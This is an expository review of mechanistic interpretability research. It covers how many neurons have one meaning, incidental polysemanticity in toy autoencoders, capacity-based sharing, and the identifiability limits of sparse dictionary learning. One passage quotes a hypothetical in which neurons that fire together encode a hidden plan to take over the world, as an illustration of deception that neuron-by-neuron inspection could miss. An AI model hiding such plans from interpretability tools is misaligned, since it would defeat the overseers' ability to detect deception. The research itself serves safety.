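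These figures are much higher than earlier ones. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, even by its most generous measure. thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata's recount on GPT-2 XL itself, described in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, gives a closer comparison. He now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The network is the same as in 2023, so the whole increase must come from better tools, a different standard for "one meaning", or both. The recount also leaves about 30% of the model's 307,200 neurons, or some 90,000, without one main meaning.

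### Predicting when a neuron fires

Goodfire followed the essay in November with a more technical report, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs. They traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the network do with its output, and grouped these uses into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

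Their best-known figure is 95% accuracy in predicting whether a neuron will fire. An AI agent experiments with a neuron and writes a description of it. A second model, the judge, reads the description and a passage of text and predicts whether the neuron fires there. The judge only has to tell passages where the neuron fires from random text, which is fairly easy. A judge given a description that mentions Colorado can easily rule out most random passages, but would have more trouble ruling out passages about Utah. As in other prediction tests, the 95% measures how often the predictions are right, not the share of neurons with one meaning.

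In a second test, which required more detailed descriptions, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then had a model simulate the neuron's activation on each token from the description alone. For strong activations, the simulation undid 73% of the damage that it could in principle have undone. They also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Together, these results make it hard to dismiss the descriptions as patterns that people read into a handful of examples.

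Both Goodfire publications report on the company's own methods. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* says that OpenAI and Goodfire have discussed an acquisition or partnership, so Goodfire also has a commercial interest in how people receive the work.

### Replies and independent tests

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK reports that he thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This is partly a dispute about how general a description can be and still count as one meaning, and more measurements of the same kind won't settle that.

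The claim about sparsity is easier to check. Tigges and colleagues found that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero for each token increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, notes that this figure comes from one model and leaves out an expert that is always on. The post applies the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model has to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%, compared with 7.8% in Tigges and colleagues' test. The share falls as models grow, but the number rises, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Larger models may therefore be sparser and still have more active neurons to explain for each token.

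Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, give Goodfire's view some outside support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They studied both what makes neurons fire and what neurons add to the residual stream. Each MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

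One of their examples is a neuron that adds "John" when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to two unrelated topics but has the same effect on the output each time, which is to promote a name. The 1% figure is therefore compatible with a much higher rate of polysemanticity in the usual sense, which concerns inputs. Cammarata would probably not see this as a problem, since Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as calling monosemanticity "almost the wrong question". He prefers to ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out.

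Other work suggests that single neurons are often too small a unit. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) factorises MLP activations into sparse combinations of neurons that are active together. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these combinations steered the models' behaviour better than autoencoder latents and a strong method that uses labelled examples. The same groups of neurons recurred in features with related meanings. Single neurons could still be too small a unit even if each one had a clear description.

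### If most neurons had one meaning

If Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron has one describable meaning, researchers could use neurons as the units for MLP activations without training a dictionary. The architecture fixes the axes, so two researchers studying the same network would start from the same neurons, avoiding the instability of sparse autoencoders. Polysemanticity would be a defect of a small minority of neurons, and researchers could measure it once they agreed on what counts as one meaning.

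Neurons also appear to be useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons using their descriptions, what activates them and what they write. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as using trained methods.

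But a unique set of neurons may not be a unique and complete set of features. The result would not carry over to the coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. A network could also represent further features as combinations of neurons that each have a clear meaning of their own. In Nanda's example in Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks form part of a plan to take over the world when they fire together. Describing each neuron separately would not reveal the plan, and even 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs. To rule out deception in the way Elhage and colleagues hoped, researchers would need to know which combinations the network uses, so they would again need a way to decide which directions count as features.

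## Incidental polysemanticity

Superposition explains polysemantic neurons as the result of a network having more features to represent than neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2023) describes a second cause. Even in a network with at least one neuron per feature, random initial weights can favour the same neuron for two unrelated features, and training can then leave that neuron representing both. This polysemanticity is incidental because the task doesn't require it. A real network could contain both kinds.

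### A network with room to spare

Their model is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. It has n features and m hidden neurons, with m at least as large as n. Each input contains exactly one feature at strength 1, so it is a list of n numbers that are all zero except for a single one. The network computes

output = ReLU(WWᵀx)

where x is the input and W is a matrix with n rows and m columns. Row i, written Wᵢ, lists the weights between feature i and the m neurons. When feature i is present, the hidden activations are exactly Wᵢ, and output j is ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ). A perfect network outputs 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for all others. For this, every row must have length 1, and no two rows may have a positive dot product.

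One way to meet both conditions is to give each feature its own neuron, with a weight of 1. Another is to let two features share a neuron, with weights of 1 and −1. The final ReLU turns their dot product of −1 into 0, and the sign of the neuron's activation shows which feature is present. Three features can't share a neuron this way, because two of their weights would have the same sign.

Training minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. Because each input contains one feature, the total is

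L = Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ]

Here ‖Wᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared weights in row i, and ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The solution with separate neurons and the one with shared neurons have exactly the same loss, since each row has a single nonzero weight in both. Which of them a network reaches therefore depends on where training starts.

### Why each feature ends up on one neuron

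Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. Up to constant factors, row i changes at the rate

dWᵢ/dt = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)Wⱼ − λ sign(Wᵢ)

Lecomte and colleagues describe the three terms as forces. The first, feature benefit, stretches the row towards length 1. The second, interference, pushes apart rows that point in similar directions. The third, regularisation, pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with equal strength.

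Leave interference aside for a moment. The size of the weight between feature i and neuron k then changes at the rate

d|Wᵢₖ|/dt = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|Wᵢₖ| − λ = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)(|Wᵢₖ| − θ), with θ = λ / (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)

Feature benefit increases a weight in proportion to its size, while regularisation reduces all weights by the same amount. Weights larger than the threshold θ therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink.

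The threshold also rises during training. The length of the row changes slowly, so the first and third forces nearly balance along the row, which gives 1 − ‖Wᵢ‖² ≈ λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ / ‖Wᵢ‖². Substituting this into the formula for θ gives

θ ≈ ‖Wᵢ‖² / ‖Wᵢ‖₁

The threshold is an average of the sizes of the remaining weights, in which larger weights count for more. Unless the remaining weights are all equal, at least one is below the average and shrinks. If a feature has weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 left, the threshold is 0.98 / 1.6, or about 0.61, so only the first weight grows. Once the other two have vanished, the threshold equals the one remaining weight, and the process stops. Lecomte and colleagues calculate that the number of nonzero weights in a row falls from m to about one in a training time of order 1/λ.

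These two forces widen the gaps between the weights without changing their order, so the neuron that starts with the largest weight for a feature ends up representing it. Because the initial weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, each of the m neurons is equally likely to be that neuron.

### When two features land on the same neuron

Interference is weak at first if there are many more neurons (m) than features (n), because random rows with many entries are nearly perpendicular. The total interference on a row starts at order n/m, and positive dot products between rows then shrink exponentially. When m equals n, though, interference and feature benefit start at a similar order of magnitude, so this part of the argument is informal. Lecomte and colleagues say they can't yet make confident theoretical claims about how the three forces act together.

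Interference becomes important later, when two rows have lost most of their weights and share only one neuron, on which both have a large weight. If the two weights have opposite signs, the dot product is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero, and the rows exert no force on each other. Both features stay on the neuron, making it polysemantic. Lecomte and colleagues call this a benign collision.

If the weights have the same sign, the collision is malign. The dot product is positive, and each feature pushes the other's weight down, with the smaller weight pushed harder. With weights of 0.8 and 0.5, the dot product is 0.4, so the push is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 on the larger weight and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 on the smaller. One or both weights soon drop to zero, and the neuron can no longer represent the corresponding feature. "Benign" and "malign" describe the collision's effect on the network's accuracy,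 but benign collisions cause the trouble for interpretability because they last.

### Counting the collisions

There are n(n−1)/2 pairs of features. Whichever neuron has the largest weight for the first feature of a pair, the chance that the same neuron has the largest weight for the second is 1/m. The chance that the two weights have opposite signs is 1/2. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about

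n(n−1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m

The birthday problem works in the same way. In a group of 23 people there is about an even chance that two share a birthday, despite the 365 days available, because 23 people form 253 pairs. For 256 features, the formula gives:

| Neurons (m) | Pairs with the same strongest neuron | Pairs with opposite signs | Share of neurons that are polysemantic |
|---|---|---|---|
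| 256 | 128 | 64 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 0.1% |

Of 256 neurons, 64 would represent two features each and 128 would represent one. The other 64 would be idle, although each could have taken over a feature from a shared neuron.

Lecomte and colleagues trained the model with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to 1/m, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate too. Nearly all the weights ended close to 0, 1 or −1, so the number hardly depends on the threshold for treating an activation as a response.

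The estimate works when m is close to n, which is a little surprising for such a simple formula. It can overcount benign pairs when one neuron has the largest initial weight for three features, because it can count two opposite-sign pairs there even though the neuron can keep only two features. It can also undercount them, because features that lose a malign collision move to other neurons, where they can form new benign pairs.

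### Noise instead of a penalty

The L1 penalty matters here because it makes each feature settle on a single neuron, so other pressures with this effect might also produce collisions. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024), the workshop version of the work, names neural noise as a second cause, again based on theory and experiments. Two features still start on the same neuron by chance, and training still strengthens the overlap.

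*Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, by Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues, helps explain how noise could replace the penalty. They found that training a network to handle random noise has the same effect as adding three terms to its loss. The neurons then fire rarely and specialise in features that vary a lot across the data. These neurons could still be polysemantic, because a tendency for each feature to use one neuron doesn't guarantee that each neuron gets only one feature.

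Noise could also lead neurons to represent several features, even without a chance overlap at initialization. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists the hypothesis that noise such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, leads networks to store information redundantly. The extra copies of one feature could then be stored on neurons that already represent others.

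### Objections to the toy model

A commenter on the 2023 post thought the result depended on never showing the network two features at once. If two features share a neuron with weights of 1 and −1 and both are present, their activations cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. This gives a squared error of 2, whereas separate neurons would give no error. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply if features could occur together, and probably to zero if they did so often enough and training lasted long enough.

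Lecomte and colleagues replied that the assumption is fairly realistic because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together, though they agreed that someone should test it. If two independent features each occur in 1% of inputs, sharing a neuron adds only about 2 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002 to the average squared error.

The L1 penalty also makes a collision hard to undo. Suppose the two features have no weight on any other neuron. Giving one of them a small weight ε on an idle neuron would reduce the error on inputs with both features only in proportion to ε², but would increase the penalty in proportion to ε. For small enough ε, the penalty rises more than the error falls, so training pushes the new weight back to zero. The features can therefore stay on the same neuron even if separating them completely would lower the loss. To prevent the collision, joint occurrences would have to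 affect training earlier, while both features still have weight on other neurons. How often that would happen is an empirical question, and the commenter wanted a version of the model with an adjustable rate of joint occurrence.

In sparse autoencoders, frequent co-occurrence may have the opposite effect. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that co-occurrence produces polysemantic latents, whether or not the features are correlated. The two effects are compatible. Features that cancel when they appear together are poorly suited to sharing a neuron, but an autoencoder penalized for every active latent can reduce the penalty by merging features that often appear together.

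The commenter also asked why the model needed an L1 penalty at all. Opposite-sign sharing costs nothing without it either, so one might expect even more mixing. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that every neuron would then have a nonzero weight for every feature, but they doubted that this would tell us much about individual neurons. For any rotation R,

(WR)(WR)ᵀ = WRRᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

so rotating the hidden space changes none of the outputs, and the layer would have no privileged basis. One could still ask about the angles between the rows, which are at least 90° in the best solutions, but it is unclear whether that should count as polysemanticity. The penalty removes the symmetry. A row of (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1, but after a rotation of 45° it becomes (0.71, 0.71), with an L1 norm of 1.41. The commenter accepted this answer.

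The result relies on L1 regularisation to create a privileged basis. Lecomte and colleagues note that L1 regularisation is not very common and is not the main reason modern networks have privileged bases. They suggest looking for the same dynamics in networks with nonlinear activation functions or layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations. A ReLU on the hidden layer would also rule out the kind of sharing they found, since it allows no negative activations. Two features on one ReLU neuron would have to be distinguished in some other way, and Lecomte and colleagues suggest that the surrounding context could do this if the two features never occur in the same context.

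### Sharing that lowers the loss

In other toy models, sharing is the best solution available. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats a layer's dimensions as a limited resource. It defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension the feature gets, calculated with the same formula that gave two thirds for each feature in the triangle. Each capacity lies between 0 and 1, and their total can't exceed the number of dimensions.

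In the best allocation of capacity, features share dimensions when a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for each of them. A feature gets its own dimension if more capacity would reduce the loss by more than this even when the feature is already fully represented. It gets no capacity if the first small amount would reduce the loss by less. Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each increase in capacity reduces the loss more than the last, it is better to represent some features fully and drop the others.

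Scherlis and colleagues work this out exactly for a network with quadratic activations. The task is to calculate a weighted sum of squared features, Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If Wᵢ again stands for the weights of feature i, the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first part is the error from giving features the wrong importance, and the second is the error from interference between them. Here k is the kurtosis, which in this case is the average of xᵢ⁴. When k is large, interference matters less relative to the first error, which favors sharing dimensions. Sharing is optimal only if k is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. If a feature is present with probability p, always at the same strength but with a random sign, then k = 1/p, so such features share dimensions only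 if they are present in fewer than a third of inputs.

One of their examples has six features and three neurons. If every feature is present a tenth of the time (k = 10) and all are equally important, each gets half a dimension. If the importance of one feature then changes while the others stay the same, according to their formulas it gets a full dimension once it is about 1.9 times as important as each of the others, and the network doesn't represent it at all if it is less than about 0.32 times as important.

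*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss of networks like those in Elhage and colleagues' experiments. The bounds are tight when features are very sparse, and they confirm some of those experiments' findings about when superposition is optimal.

When the quadratic model has enough dimensions for every feature, sharing has no benefit, because perpendicular directions bring the loss to zero and any overlap adds to it. In Lecomte and colleagues' network, features can share even when there is room for them not to. Two features in a benign collision each have a capacity of 1 / (1 + 1), or half a dimension. With 256 features and 256 neurons, the 128 paired features would use 64 dimensions and the other 128 would use one each. The total would be 192 dimensions, leaving a quarter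 of the layer's capacity unused.

### Telling the causes apart

Looking at one neuron can't show why it is polysemantic. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained with too few dimensions also stored features in opposite pairs, the same geometry as a benign collision. A benign collision also meets their formal test for superposition, because two opposite directions are linearly dependent. Shi and colleagues say that polysemantic responses alone don't establish the source of the mixing. To show that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, researchers need to recover that many features, and a list of neuron labels doesn't do so.

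A better test in a toy model is to add neurons. If features share neurons for lack of room, the sharing should stop once there is a neuron for every feature. Incidental sharing should instead decline gradually, in inverse proportion to the number of neurons. In a real network, nobody knows the number of features, and larger networks may learn more of them. A slow decline could therefore mean either that most sharing is incidental or that the network still has too little room.

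Another test is to retrain the network from different random weights. Under the incidental account, the chance that a given pair of features shares a neuron again is 1/(2m) in a layer of m neurons, or one in 512 for 256 neurons. Under the capacity account, mostly the same features should share neurons each time, because sharing depends on a feature's importance and sparsity. Their partners might still change, because many arrangements can be equally good.

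Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, found that some patterns of interference between seemingly unrelated features recur across separately trained language models, and argue that polysemanticity is therefore not purely a matter of chance. This makes it unlikely that random initialisation explains all of it. But they measured overlaps between the directions of autoencoder latents, and their results don't show what share of polysemantic neurons are incidental.

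Superposition can also hide how similar two networks' representations are, according to *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2026). Two networks could represent the same features but mix them differently, so comparing their neurons would understate their similarity. Researchers would have to identify the features before asking which of them share neurons.

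Snapshots from training could also help. Lecomte and colleagues ask whether the final network contains enough information to separate the two causes, or whether one needs to know how it developed during training. If a neuron already had the largest weight for two unrelated features at the start, that would suggest a collision. Under Cammarata's recursive generalization, the second meaning would appear later, as an extension of the first.

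One could also duplicate a polysemantic neuron, as Lecomte and colleagues suggest, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that later layers receive the same total, then adding a little noise to the incoming weights and training for a few more steps. Each copy might then end up with one of the features. In their toy model, each feature should settle on the copy where the noise gave it the larger weight. The features should therefore separate only about half the time, and one might have to repeat the procedure. Separating them would not prove that the polysemanticity was incidental, because the extra copy also adds capacity. A fairer test would keep the number of neurons constant by removing an idle one.

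Other recent measurements in language models leave the cause open. Haider and colleagues say the overlaps they measured between labels are a problem whatever caused them. They mention tokenisation as a possible cause, because it splits words into pieces that can mean different things in different contexts. Ait Hou and Hwa found neurons that respond to a word form in all its senses, which can be explained without a shortage of room or a random collision. Lecomte and colleagues asked in 2023 whether most polysemanticity in real networks is incidental, and there is still no clear answer.

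### Well defined but hard to remove

In the toy model, polysemanticity is a well-defined problem. The experimenters choose the n features, a solution with one neuron per feature exists, and anyone can count how many neurons depart from it. But the count depends on what one treats as a unit. If one counts each sign of a neuron's activation separately, as Cammarata does, a neuron in a benign collision represents one feature with each sign, so it is no longer polysemantic. This change of unit is substantive because the sign shows which feature is present, whereas it does not distinguish lipstick from boar.

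The toy model's input features are also perpendicular to one another. Lecomte and colleagues note that if features are not at least approximately perpendicular, it becomes less clear what polysemanticity means.

Even with a clear definition, adding neurons is an inefficient way to remove incidental polysemanticity. With n features and m neurons, the expected number of polysemantic neurons falls below one only when m exceeds about n²/4. For 256 features that is about 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature. For 10,000 features it is 25 million, or 2,500 per feature. A smaller increase still helps, because the fraction of features that share a neuron is about n/2m, which falls from a half with one neuron per feature to 5% with ten.

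A less demanding goal is for every feature to have at least one unit of its own, even if other units are still mixed. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a result of this kind for the starting weights of sparse autoencoders. With enough units, each feature has, with high probability, a unit aligned with it and not with other features, which helps training recover the feature.

Incidental collisions depend on the starting weights and the path training takes, so changing training may require fewer resources than adding neurons. But to choose which neurons to duplicate, or to check whether duplicating them worked, researchers need to know which features the neurons represent. In a trained network, they would first have to find those features from the activations.

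## Identifiability of features

To find features, researchers must use the activation vectors alone to infer both the features' directions and how strongly each feature was present in each vector. Features are identifiable if the activation vectors determine them uniquely, up to harmless changes such as order and scale. Whether they are identifiable depends on what one assumes about how the activation vectors arise.

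### Three ways to lose the features

Most theorems start from an additive generative model, which writes the sum in the linear representation hypothesis with a matrix:

h = Wf

Here f lists the strengths of n features on one input, the columns of W are the features' directions, and h is the activation vector, which has m entries. The model also specifies how often each feature occurs, how strong it is and which features occur together. Three different things can go wrong on the way back from h to the features:

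- Compression can destroy information, if two lists of strengths that can both occur give the same h.
- A decoder can fail to compute f from h even though W is known and the information is there.
- W itself can remain undetermined, however many activation vectors one collects.

The triangle of three features in two dimensions shows the difference between losing information and failing to read it out. If all three features can be present at once, their directions can cancel, and the information is lost. If at most two can be present and strengths are never negative, only one combination of feature strengths can produce each activation vector. For example, only features 1 and 2 at full strength produce the vector (0.5, 0.87). The simple ReLU readout returned half of each strength, but a better decoder could have returned the right values.

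The width a layer needs for recovery depends on the type of decoder, but such results take W as given. In a trained network W is unknown. For any invertible matrix A,

Wf = (WA⁻¹)(Af)

so the directions in WA⁻¹, with the strengths Af, explain every activation vector just as well. If A only reorders or rescales the features, the change is harmless. Ruling out every other A takes assumptions about f.

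### Gaussian features and rotations

Independence alone is not enough. Suppose that "cat" and "car" are independent features whose strengths x and y follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. The cloud of points is round, and it looks the same after any rotation. Now define

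u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

Both u and v have variance 1, and their covariance is half the difference between the variances of x and y, which is zero. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so u and v are independent Gaussian features with the same distribution as x and y. Up to scale, they are the strengths of "cat + car" and "cat − car", which fit every activation vector as well as "cat" and "car" do, as shown earlier. Here the statistics match too, so even unlimited data could not distinguish the two pairs. The same holds for any number of features and any rotation R, with Rf as the features and WRᵀ as the directions. Unequal variances alone don't help, because one can rescale the features to equal variance before rotating them. They do help if the directions must also be perpendicular and have length one, but directions in superposition can't all be perpendicular.

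Other distributions lack this symmetry. Kurtosis, which also determined when features share dimensions in the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, makes the difference visible. If x and y are independent and both have kurtosis k, the mixture x cos θ + y sin θ has kurtosis

3 + (k − 3)(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

Gaussian features have a kurtosis of 3, so the kurtosis is 3 in every direction. For features present on a tenth of inputs in that model, the kurtosis is 10 along either feature and 6.5 halfway between them. Someone who sees only the activations can find these features by rescaling the activations so that every direction has variance 1, then looking for the directions with the highest kurtosis.

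Independent component analysis is a family of methods for separating mixed signals. Its classical theorem requires that the features be independent, that at most one be Gaussian, and that their directions be linearly independent. The data then determine the directions up to order and scale. The last condition rules out superposition, because more than m directions in m dimensions are always linearly dependent.

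Dictionary learning relies on sparsity to identify features. Suppose that two independent features each occur on 10% of inputs, with varying strengths. Then 18% of the activation vectors contain exactly one feature and lie on one of two lines through the origin, while only 1% contain both. These lines are the feature directions and would be visible on a plot. A dictionary with these directions needs 0.2 active units per input on average, compared with about 0.38 for a dictionary rotated by 45°, which needs two units for nearly every nonzero vector. Since a plane can contain many such lines, the method can also handle superposition, where there are more features than dimensions.

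According to *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Spielman and colleagues showed in 2012 that a fast algorithm can recover both the dictionary and the strengths if the strengths come from certain sparse random distributions. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) notes that the classical theory typically assumes that features occur independently and that their directions overlap little. Independence is a poor assumption for concepts such as "animal" and "dog".

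### Animals and dogs

Suppose the feature "animal" occurs alone on 8% of inputs and together with "dog" on another 2%, always at strength 1. "Dog" never occurs alone, since every dog is an animal. Let perpendicular unit vectors a and d represent the two features. The activation vector is then a on 8% of inputs, a + d on 2%, and zero on the rest.

A dictionary with the directions a and d needs one active unit on 8% of inputs and two on 2%, for an average of 0.08 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.12. A dictionary with a and a + d needs only one active unit on each of these inputs, for an average of 0.10. Both reconstruct every vector perfectly, so a method that minimises the number of active units selects the dictionary with the mixed direction, a + d. A penalty on total activation also favours this dictionary. If all dictionary directions have length one, the mixed unit needs an activation of √2 on dogs, so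 the average total activation is 0.08 + 0.02 × 1.41, or about 0.108, compared with 0.12 for the dictionary with a and d.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can implement the mixed dictionary with two latents:

f₁ = ReLU((a − d) · h), with decoder direction a

f₂ = ReLU(d · h), with decoder direction a + d

For an animal other than a dog, h = a and the latents are 1 and 0. For a dog, h = a + d and the latents are 0 and 1.

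Chanin and colleagues named this failure feature absorption. The dog latent has absorbed the animal direction, so f₁, the latent that seems to detect animals, does not activate on any dog and misses a fifth of all animals. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate f₁ would see cats and horses, label it "animal", and could easily overlook the missing dogs.

The mixed dictionary is wrong only because the example is defined so that "animal" and "dog" generated the data. The activation vectors would have exactly the same distribution if the generating features were instead "animal other than a dog", with direction a, and "dog", with direction a + d, and the two never occurred together. No number of samples could therefore distinguish the two pairs of features. Assuming independence would not help, because the features in each pair are dependent. An input with "dog" but without "animal"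 would distinguish the pairs, since no sum of positive multiples of a and a + d equals d, but no such input exists because every dog is an animal. Researchers could still look at how later layers use the two directions, which the activations alone don't show.

Sparsity still favors units that mix features when a dictionary has more units. A dictionary with a separate unit for every combination of features that occurs never needs more than one active unit at a time. For 20 features that can occur in any combination, it would need over a million units. The limit on dictionary size is therefore part of what keeps units from representing combinations, an effect people tend to attribute to sparsity.

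### The cost of keeping features separate

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* gives a more general theory of such cases. It compares dictionaries by their rate R, distortion D and polysemanticity P. R is the average number of active latents per input, and D is the average squared error. P measures how far the latents are from single features. It is the average, over all latents, of 1 minus the squared cosine between the latent's direction and the closest true feature. The direction a + d has a squared cosine of 0.5 with both a and d, so the dictionary with a and a + d has a P of 0.25.

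If strengths are 0 or 1 and feature directions are perpendicular and of length one, every monosemantic dictionary in this model obeys a simple law: R + D equals the average number of features present. Each feature on an input either takes up one active latent or adds 1 to the squared error. In the animal example the total is always 0.12, and only the mixed dictionary can get below it:

| Directions in the dictionary | Active latents (R) | Squared error (D) | R + D | P |
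|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and d | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| a only | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0 |
| d only | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0 |
| a and a + d | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

A monosemantic dictionary must therefore use more active latents to match the mixed dictionary's error. Almost by definition, monosemantic dictionaries have some such disadvantage whenever the best dictionary is mixed. The theory is more informative in explaining how the data determine when a mixed dictionary is better.

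Mixing features in one latent can also reduce a dictionary's error when it has fewer latents than there are features, which researchers call feature hedging. Suppose there are three features, "dog", "car" and "collar", and two latents, which may both be active at once. A monosemantic dictionary might represent "dog" and "car" and leave out "collar". One could replace the "dog" latent with a "dog + collar" latent that is active only when both are present. This removes an error of 1 from every input where a dog wears a collar and adds an error of 1 to every input with a dog and no collar. It lowers the total error if more than half of the dogs wear collars.

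Earlier work had explained hedging by correlations between features, but whether it happens depends on how often the features occur together. If "collar" occurs on 60% of inputs and the other two features on 70% each, all independently, then 60% of dogs wear collars and merging "dog" and "collar" lowers the error, although the two are uncorrelated. If 40% of dogs wear collars and collars are very rare otherwise, the correlation is strong but merging raises the error. The distinction matters most for common features, because a rare feature can accompany more than half of another feature's occurrences only if the two are positively correlated.

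These formulas assume perpendicular directions, which rules out superposition. The paper also reports an experiment with 20 features in 6 dimensions, where directions have to overlap. Each input had about 0.6 features present on average, and the trained autoencoders showed the same three-way trade-off. The paper concludes that reducing polysemanticity without a higher rate or distortion requires different training data, since a better architecture or optimiser can't remove the trade-off. Another option is to accept the higher rate or distortion, which in the animal example means 0.02 extra active latents per input.

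The paper also applies the theory to measures of interpretability for real autoencoders, where nobody knows the true features. If a measure tracks polysemanticity, its best achievable value should improve as one allows more active latents or more error. On autoencoders for Google's Gemma model, none of nine common measures clearly passed this test. An automated interpretability score ordered 89% of the relevant pairs of autoencoders incorrectly. This evidence against the score is weaker than it looks, because the theorem concerns the best possible dictionary at each rate and distortion, while the test compares trained autoencoders, which may be far from the best.

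### Zero error without any true feature

An autoencoder may mix features that occur together if the pressure towards sparsity is strong, but if the pressure is weak, it can reconstruct the data perfectly without containing a single true feature. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) proves that such perfect reconstruction without true features is possible in a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, transcoders (which predict a network component's output from its input) and crosscoders (which look for features shared by several layers or models). The analysis assumes that features are so sparse that inputs with two or more of them hardly affect the error. The error is then zero exactly when the method reproduces each feature direction on its own, and many different weights achieve this when there are more latents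 than features.

For example, suppose two features lie along the axes of a plane, and four latents point along the diagonals, in the directions (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71), (−0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each latent's activation is the ReLU of the dot product of the input with the latent's direction. For the feature (1, 0), the first two latents each have an activation of 0.71, and their contributions, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), add up to (1, 0). The four latents also reconstruct every other vector in the plane, though none of them points along a feature. A strong enough sparsity penalty would rule out this dictionary, because it uses two latents for a feature that one could represent. But the theorem's objective is the reconstruction error alone, and sparsity enters only through the activation function.

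Training can also stop at a bad solution. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features and two latents, only one of which may be active at a time. One latent responds to both features and always outputs (½, ½), while the other never activates. The total error is 1, although a dictionary with one latent per feature would bring it to 0. As long as the active latent still responds to both features, no change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the error. This may explain why trained autoencoders contain dead latents, which never activate, and why resetting them helps. Tang and colleagues propose tying some latents to directions that researchers already know. This greatly improved recovery on synthetic data, but it requires information about the features from outside the autoencoder.

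### How rare is rare enough

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines when the best possible autoencoder recovers the true feature strengths. In its model, features occur independently, and each is absent with probability S. The encoder and decoder share weights, with no biases or sparsity penalty. Cui and colleagues can guarantee full recovery only as S approaches 1. The best solution is also unique in that limit if there are as many latents as features.

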